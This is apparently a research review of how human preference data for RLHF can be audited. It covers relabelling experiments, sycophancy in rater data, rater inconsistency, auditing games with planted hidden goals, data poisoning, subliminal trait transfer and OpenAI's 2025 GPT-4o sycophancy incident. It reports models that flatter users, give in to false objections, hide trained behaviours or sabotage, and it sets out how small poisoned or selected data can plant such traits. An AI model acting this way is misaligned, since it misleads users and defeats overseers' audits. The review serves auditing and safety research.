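All these effects are correlations, so a feature may predict choices because it tends to occur with something else that raters liked. The researchers point out that a model can learn the feature anyway.

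### Relabelling and removing records

Retraining a model on altered data gives stronger evidence that a pattern matters. Movva and colleagues took the Arena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a reward model with about three billion parameters on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The model trained on the original labels chose the safe response 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained after 1,000 swaps chose it 46.2% of the time, and scores on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

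This is good evidence that a small, identifiable group of records can make a reward model favour unsafe responses. However, the improved model still failed more than half of the safety items, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. The swaps also replaced the voters' judgement with the researchers' own.

The same 1,000 records influence Arena's public ranking of models. When the researchers recalculated the ranking with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers could not tell from the ranking alone how much of it came from votes against refusals.

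Chehbouni and colleagues noticed that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where workers were trying to provoke the model. They suspected that models learned to associate these groups with harm. To test this, they trained three older models once on the full dataset and once on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, then measured how often each model refused safe and unsafe prompts.

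| Base model | Safe prompts refused, full → filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused, full → filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% → 23.2% | 61.2% → 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% → 17.2% | 44.2% → 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% → 21.4% | 62.5% → 59.3% |

Unnecessary refusals fell in two of the three models, but justified refusals fell in all three, so part of the change was a general drop in caution. The researchers did not test removing the same number of prompts at random for comparison. Their results for individual groups fit the suspicion better. On safe prompts that differed only in the group they named, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those about African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older".

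In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets that developers use for direct preference optimisation. They scored each pair with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time in four of the datasets. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, where a missing feature or syntax error makes the worse response easier to spot. The researchers describe the mismatches as potentially misaligned pairs, but a reward model is itself trained on preference data and can be wrong. Not all the recorded choices came from people. In UltraFeedback, for instance, GPT-4 supplied the labels.

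The researchers then combined the datasets, keeping only well-written prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. A Llama model with eight billion parameters trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs had an average benchmark score of 54.2, compared with 54.0 for the best single dataset, which was over 50% larger. The score rose to 56.0 when the researchers relaxed the standard for some prompts and added 20,000 more examples, mainly of mathematics and code. The stricter filtering had removed useful material along with the noise. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the gain is weak evidence that the cleaned data better represents what people prefer.

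### What "chosen" means

A preference label can be correct and still mislead someone who doesn't know which responses the rater was choosing between. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses listed as the harmless choice in HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% were desirable responses, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the question, repeated it or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

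The choices may all have been reasonable, but a comparison records only which response was better, and training makes that response more likely even if both are bad. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Some of these responses were statements that it didn't understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their refusal rates probably include some of these statements. Only one researcher read each conversation, and a second might have classified some conversations differently.

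An earlier attempt to describe the values in such data shows how easily a conversation's topic can be mistaken for a preference. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) listed seven groups of human values from the philosophical literature. Five annotators first labelled the same 200 texts with high agreement (0.85, where 1 is perfect). The team then labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF texts by hand, assigning 37% to information seeking and 31% to wisdom and knowledge, but only 3% to justice and rights. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In a manual check of 500 results, 84% were correct.

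Obi and colleagues conclude that values such as justice and well-being are underrepresented. This is a fair description of what people talked about, but weak evidence of what they preferred. If raters had favoured a value, it should appear more often in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones. The classifier put 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each under justice and rights.

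Part of the reason is probably that the classifier read at most 128 tokens, while the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the last response. In a long conversation, the classifier may never have reached the part that differed. This design could not detect preferences in the two other datasets. For OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the team used the first answer to each question, whether or not raters had preferred it. The other dataset consists of single answers to instructions.

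### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. A common explanation is that raters like agreement, so RLHF trains models to agree.

The main early evidence came from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of responses by 23 features, including whether a response matches the user's beliefs, and uses them to predict which response the rater chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, almost as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

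The later paper *ELEPHANT* (2025) separated kinds of agreement. It examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, with two thirds of the requests coming from PRISM. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In the presenter's case, a rater with these preferences would reward sympathy but not necessarily agreement that the talk was bound to fail.

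The most detailed re-analysis is Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers note that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so they used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. They also had it score each response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and compared the preferred response in each pair with the other one.

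| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters' preference for the more agreeable response was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

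These results narrow the 2023 finding but do not overturn it. The earlier analysis separated the effect of matching a user's views from the effects of other features, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the overall gap and asked whether the agreement was deserved. Raters generally do not seem to want flattery, but some groups reward it in some situations. The figures depend on an automated grader, though it matched the researchers' own majority verdict on 92% of 299 test items. Two other grading models also produced gaps in the same direction.

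A weak preference in the data could still have a strong effect on a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a dataset full of valid claims might teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational, and it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible. According to the summary of its mathematical analysis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of a model's drift depends on whether the starting model's responses that endorse the user's view tend to receive higher learned rewards than its other responses. An auditor couldn't determine this from the preference dataset alone and would also need the reward model and samples from the starting model.

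### Raters who contradict themselves

All these analyses treat a recorded choice as a sign of what someone preferred. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption. Their most striking figures come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful individual prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than choosing between responses.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random set, while a ratio well below 1 suggests a settled view of the theme.

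The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points lower than the other half's. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated majority verdicts with panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if at least three rated it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the other half did so on 11. A small shift in ratings can flip the verdict on a prompt near the midpoint, so the paper's figure of 18.6% for changed verdicts does not mean that opinions changed drastically.

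The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for a graphic account of its injuries and decline. Someone who rates everything about animal cruelty at 90 gets a very low ratio. Someone who rates the milder request at 40 and the graphic one at 90 gets a higher ratio and a lower average, but may have read more carefully. Careful distinctions could therefore explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, and removing the raters who make them would make the data stricter but not more reliable.

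Repeated items provide more direct evidence. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Some cases may have a simpler explanation: PRISM raters scored several responses together, so a plain greeting could score high beside poor alternatives and low beside better ones. The 44 cases also include only contradictory scores, so they can't show how common contradictions are.

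PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but it has a few pairs that make the same request in different words. Ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Inattention could explain some of this, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

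Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same item twice. Researchers therefore cannot check raters' consistency this way in most released data.

### How far released data resembles developers' logs

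Current datasets may not have some of these faults. The nonsensical responses in HH-RLHF came from models that are now more than four years old, and today's models rarely misunderstand a simple question. Raters now probably choose between two competent responses, which is harder, and their tastes and guidelines may matter more. The Arena votes are more recent, but they come from visitors who had no guidelines, so they are weak evidence of how paid raters choose when they follow instructions.

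The released datasets are also incomplete, and researchers narrow them further. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics, programming and languages other than English. They also found the Community Alignment dataset too sparse to estimate many preferences for each person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. Neither team could examine comparisons that the datasets' makers had discarded before release.

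No one outside the leading developers can say how much these differences matter. Even the public datasets record different preferences about refusals, jokes and flattery, so their average would be a poor estimate of what a private log contains.

The methods are easier to apply to other datasets than the findings. Movva and colleagues' analysis needs only the responses and the choices, so a developer could run it on its own log and publish the list of features without releasing any conversations. Readers would still have to trust the developer about which records it had included.

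## Controlled experiments on what data access adds

Re-analysing a dataset can reveal a flaw, but it can't show whether someone testing the finished model would have found the same flaw without the data. To measure what data access adds, researchers plant a known flaw in a model and count how often auditors with different kinds of access find it.

### Searching for a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known experiment of this kind, an Anthropic game in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal. Each person can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample.

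In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with an automated auditor, a language model that works through many steps using tools. It could chat with the suspect model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The auditor found the goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early theory. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to its success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditor, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

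Auditors can also find many planted faults without seeing any training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave each version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. An automated auditor that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, counting an attempt as successful if any of ten guesses was right. The rate was 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue.

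These rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, which look more like human feedback records. Concealment also matters. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

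### Reading the data or questioning the model

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), which a malicious customer can use to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on harmful datasets and five on benign ones. An automated auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10 without knowing which group the model belonged to. The researchers audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

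| What the auditor could do | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
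| Read, question and run a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all the tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models revealed almost nothing, because many of them misbehaved only when a prompt took a particular form. An auditor who had read the data could learn that form and use it in the test. The summaries helped because they covered every record, so the auditor could find a dataset in which only 1% of the records were harmful.

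Small differences in the table mean little because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows just one false alarm. Adding the summaries to the adapted test cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at that threshold, but made almost no difference at 5%. The advantage of reading the data over questioning the models is large at both thresholds. A lead auditor that reviewed ten separate audits, each with access to the data and the models, detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

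These datasets contained example answers rather than preference comparisons. They were also hard to audit by reading, because Egler and colleagues chose attacks in which every record looked harmless to a content filter. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better.

### Corrupted preference labels

Corrupting less than 1% of preference data can change how a model behaves. *SAFER* (2025) reviews this research and reports that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a harmful hidden behaviour through direct preference optimisation. In another study, reversing 0.3% of the labels changed the model's behaviour and evaded conventional defences. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, these shares would be about 850 and 510 records, so someone who read a few hundred records at random might see only one or two corrupted ones.

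*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a benchmark, PoisonBench, that showed a log-linear relationship between the share of preference data that is corrupted and the effect of the corruption. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, increasing the share from 0.1% to 1% adds as much damage as increasing it from 1% to 10%.

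Most of these studies demonstrate the damage but don't test whether anyone could detect the cause. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and reversed some of the labels, so that 6.56% wrongly favoured long responses in one experiment and 4.17% wrongly favoured sycophantic ones in another.

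To find these records, the researchers trained a reward model on the data and collected a small reference set of comparisons they trusted. They then estimated how the reward model's loss on the reference set would change if a training record d counted slightly more:

influence(d) = −∇L(reference)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the loss on record d changes as the model's parameters change, and ∇L(reference) does the same for the reference set. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the record makes the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons, so its label is suspect.

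Given one corrupted and one intact record, the influence method ranked the corrupted one as more suspect 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler statistical filters scored about 60%. The researchers also asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught fewer corrupted records than the influence method, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

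The method also found errors that nobody had planted. When Min and colleagues applied it to the original HH-RLHF labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 wrong. Because more than a third of the suspect labels were right, an auditor should use the ranking to choose which records to review rather than delete them automatically.

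An auditor with the records could train the reward model independently, as the researchers did on a single graphics card. The reference set is harder to obtain because its comparisons, though only fifty were needed, had to resemble the training data and target a particular bias. When the reference set came from another dataset, the ranking was right only 62% of the time.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

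A record can also affect a model in ways unrelated to its visible content. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). In a typical version of their experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training, although the training data never mentions them.

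The effect doesn't always occur. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that the standard training method barely changed two Llama models, although small adjustments to the method produced the effect in them. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in size, architecture and training text. That study used base models, which have not gone through post-training, and simple traits such as a preference for an animal.

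*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related preferences often increased more in the student than the teacher's own preference did. An auditor who tested a model only for the suspected trait could therefore miss the effect.

The important question for human feedback is whether a choice between two responses can carry a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI feedback. A neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge model told to love an animal determined which became "chosen" and which "rejected". The researchers trained one copy of the student on these labels and another with the labels swapped.

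If the labels carried the preference, the first copy should favour the judge's animal more. It did so on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, about what chance would produce.

The researchers obtained these results with an unusual method, calculating how much the judge's instruction changed the probability of each sequence. When they instead had the judge choose between two sequences, as in ordinary AI feedback, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the effect disappeared or reversed. A judge that acquired its preference through training did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. The judge and student were also copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that ordinary AI judges pass on hidden traits, and they do not show that human raters do. A blog post, *Do LLMs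 learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, describes a small experiment with human preference data, but its author warns that noise or confounding could explain the patterns.

There is stronger evidence that a developer's selection of records can have a hidden effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) started with ordinary preference datasets and kept only pairs that leaned very slightly towards a chosen behaviour. Most of these pairs looked unrelated to the behaviour, but together they were enough to produce it, even in models from other families. Hu and colleagues repeated this with 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public dataset and made five models more sycophantic or more malicious.

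These experiments discarded records but changed no labels, so an auditor would need the discarded records, or the rule for discarding them, to see that the selection was unusual.

### Detecting what a reader cannot see

Reading the data is a poor way to find these hidden effects. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, the model with subliminal training data was the hardest to detect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four datasets of innocuous-looking records. Training on one of them raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the model's favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword filter nor GPT-4o predicted a shift from any of the four. But the researchers had already used keyword filters, language models and human readers to remove revealing records, so this failure was partly a result of the test's design.

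Wang and colleagues' alternative method takes the average of a model's internal activity while it processes the data and adds it to the model's activity while it answers test questions. The method predicted the right direction for three of the four datasets but badly underestimated the size of the Reagan effect, putting it at 22.0%. For the fourth, it predicted that a preference for New York City would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut it to 3.4%. The researchers had to know which preferences to test, and they reported the best result from a range of settings, which an auditor who didn't know the answer could not identify.

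Hu and colleagues' method does not require a guess about the trait. It searches for the instruction s that makes the recorded responses y to the prompts x most probable, by minimising

average of −ln p(y | x, s).

If a model wrote the responses under a hidden instruction, that instruction should, in theory, give the lowest value. The program first finds a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then has the model put it into words. The program builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit the data. This text named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, while seven standard search methods never found it.

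An adapted version also worked on the selected preference pairs. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that revealed the sycophancy or malice. Randomly selected pairs from the same dataset almost always produced generic instructions. The recovered instructions can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in an instruction to flatter people.

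The method recovered the trait even from data that had barely changed the Llama models' behaviour. Testing those models would have revealed little, but another model trained on the same data might acquire the trait. Here, data access provides information that testing the model does not. But Hu and colleagues tried the method only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and a single instruction may capture only a dataset's strongest effect.

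### A fault that nobody planted

Unlike most real faults, planted faults are known to the researchers, who have often trained the model to hide them. Anthropic warns that such faults may not be representative. Detection rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often an audit of a commercial log would succeed, but they are useful for comparing kinds of access.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines an accidental fault in OLMo 3, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers asked the seven-billion-parameter version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

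Reading the roughly 260,000 preference pairs would not have revealed the cause. Only 4% contained more than one exchange with a user. An automated search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none of these showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect, although the same filter works well against other faults.

This happened because of which models had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, the chosen response came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. Across these 15 models, ln(s_C/s_R) accounted for about three quarters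 of the variation in how often they gave in (R² = 0.76), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses gave in.

This fault resembles subliminal learning more than a batch of corrupted labels, because no small group of records caused it. Users could see it in answers to ordinary questions, but the researchers needed the data to explain it. Although no human rater had chosen between these responses, human labels could plausibly produce a similar effect if raters usually prefer the more capable model's answers and that model is also more sycophantic.

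To check for this, an auditor would need to know which model wrote each response. The Tülu 3 dataset did not include this information, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate whether their formula explained the slight fall in the model's sycophancy during preference training.

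## Incidents, leaks and raters' own accounts

Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to its preference pairs because the developers had published them. ChatGPT showed more conspicuous sycophancy in April 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine the data behind it. Public knowledge of the cause comes from OpenAI's own explanations. Evidence about how raters work comes mainly from leaked documents, interviews with journalists and a union survey.

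### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes replies that endorsed harmful ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

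OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, meaning users' immediate reactions to a response, and too little on how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The second explanation, dated 2 May, is more detailed. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that these rules cover subjective traits such as empathy as well as firm safety limits, with examples of good and bad responses. The weight given to each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

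The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also used user feedback in new ways, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

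The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If people click before they know whether the advice was any good, OpenAI needed another kind of feedback. If the clicks counted for too much, a lower weight might have been enough. It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. The first explanation describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of teaching OpenAI's models, but the second calls the thumbs signal an addition. Perhaps OpenAI had used the clicks differently before, such as to select training examples.

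OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
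| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small group of users | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and usage | These users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

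That admission makes the company's account of its own decisions fairly credible. The company is more tentative about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". Outsiders could not check how much weight the clicks had, what the primary reward signal measured, or how often users had rewarded flattery.

### Whether the log would have shown the fault

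With a complete preference log, an auditor could probably have found part of the problem by scoring a sample of responses for agreeableness, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with public datasets, and checking whether the more agreeable ones received more thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" but gives no figure. Clicks are harder to interpret than comparisons because each one rates a single response, so a user who liked a flattering answer did not see an honest alternative.

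The same records can produce an honest model or a flattering one, depending on how the signals are weighted, so the log alone would not have been enough. Suppose the panicking presenter asks for an opinion on some confusing slides. The primary signal scores an honest response 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest response wins 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering response wins 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering response scores higher whenever the thumbs signal has more than about 44% of the weight.

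An auditor would therefore also have needed the weights and the other reward signals. Even then, separating the effects of the changes would have been hard. OpenAI had found that each change looked beneficial on its own. Testing every combination of just the three it names would require eight versions of the model, including one with none of them, which outsiders had no means of training.

Testing the explanation about short-term feedback requires different evidence. An auditor would have to follow the same users over time to see, for instance, whether people who liked flattering advice later complained about its results. The auditor would need a user ID and timestamp for every click, and access to records of what each user did afterwards.

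Records would have been most useful before the release, because the update's flattery became obvious within days of it, and an outside audit would probably not have found the problem sooner. Before the release, one of the best warnings was testers' feeling that something was off. An auditor who received only preference records would have missed that warning, so an audit would also need to cover test results and the reasons for the decision to launch.

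OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also admitted that its release notes had too little information, and said it would explain the known limitations of small updates. It did not promise outsiders any access to feedback records.

### Project Lily

More than a year later, leaked documents showed that OpenAI was paying people to discourage the behaviour that some of its users had rewarded. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors were rating responses to real ChatGPT prompts. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the prompts.

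A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. The dashboard doesn't show the username, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's ChatGPT memories, which can include earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live.

The contractor's own summary could help an auditor understand why raters disagreed. If one rater wrote that the panicking presenter "wants practical steps" and another wrote "wants reassurance", the auditor would know that they had understood the request differently. A pair of texts marked "chosen" and "rejected" leaves this out. It also leaves out the memory summary, which could explain why a rater preferred a response that looks odd without it.

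One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), relaying further details from the investigation, reports that reviewers look out for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not to claim to know what an experience is like or to express a taste "as a chef".

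These contractors are extending OpenAI's policy, in Coyne's sense, rather than reporting their own tastes. If their ratings showed no preference for flattery, they might simply have been following the guide. Outsiders could judge the policy from the guides, but they would need the records to see how raters interpret a phrase such as "appropriately warm", which could favour either response to the presenter.

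One insider said that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. If so, an auditor would need to know which version of the guidelines applied to each rating. This account comes from one person, whereas the rules about style come from documents. Tech Times UK's article relies on 404 Media's investigation, so it does not independently confirm either the account or the rules.

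Project Lily's reviewers also do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and Tech Times UK infers that other teams probably do. An auditor who received only this project's records might wrongly conclude that OpenAI cares more about tone than truth. The auditor would also need a list of all the feedback projects and an explanation of how the company combines their results. Tech Times UK calls the project part of OpenAI's evaluation process, while Cox writes of contractors training ChatGPT. A rating used only to compare models has a less direct effect than one used to train a reward model.

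OpenAI told Cox that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to detect and remove personal information from conversations before contractors receive them, but acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication. Where OpenAI discloses this may matter under European privacy law.

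Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that the review covers users who switch on the relevant setting, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that four contract workers at Meta described reading real conversations with the company's chatbot. Fortune (2025) calls the use of human reviewers common industry practice. OpenAI is therefore probably not unusual in having people read chats, but a guide from one project at one company is weak evidence of what other companies tell their raters to prefer.

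### Raters who use AI

Eight days after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors on OpenAI projects had been using AI to do their work. Cox had obtained more internal documents and interviewed three contractors from various projects, which can include more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, are not allowed to use AI. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One said this happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

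Three people's accounts are too few to show how common this is, and the one who estimated its frequency gave no figures. But the company's contractors had written rules for catching AI use, which suggests the problem wasn't isolated. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors to AI companies. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

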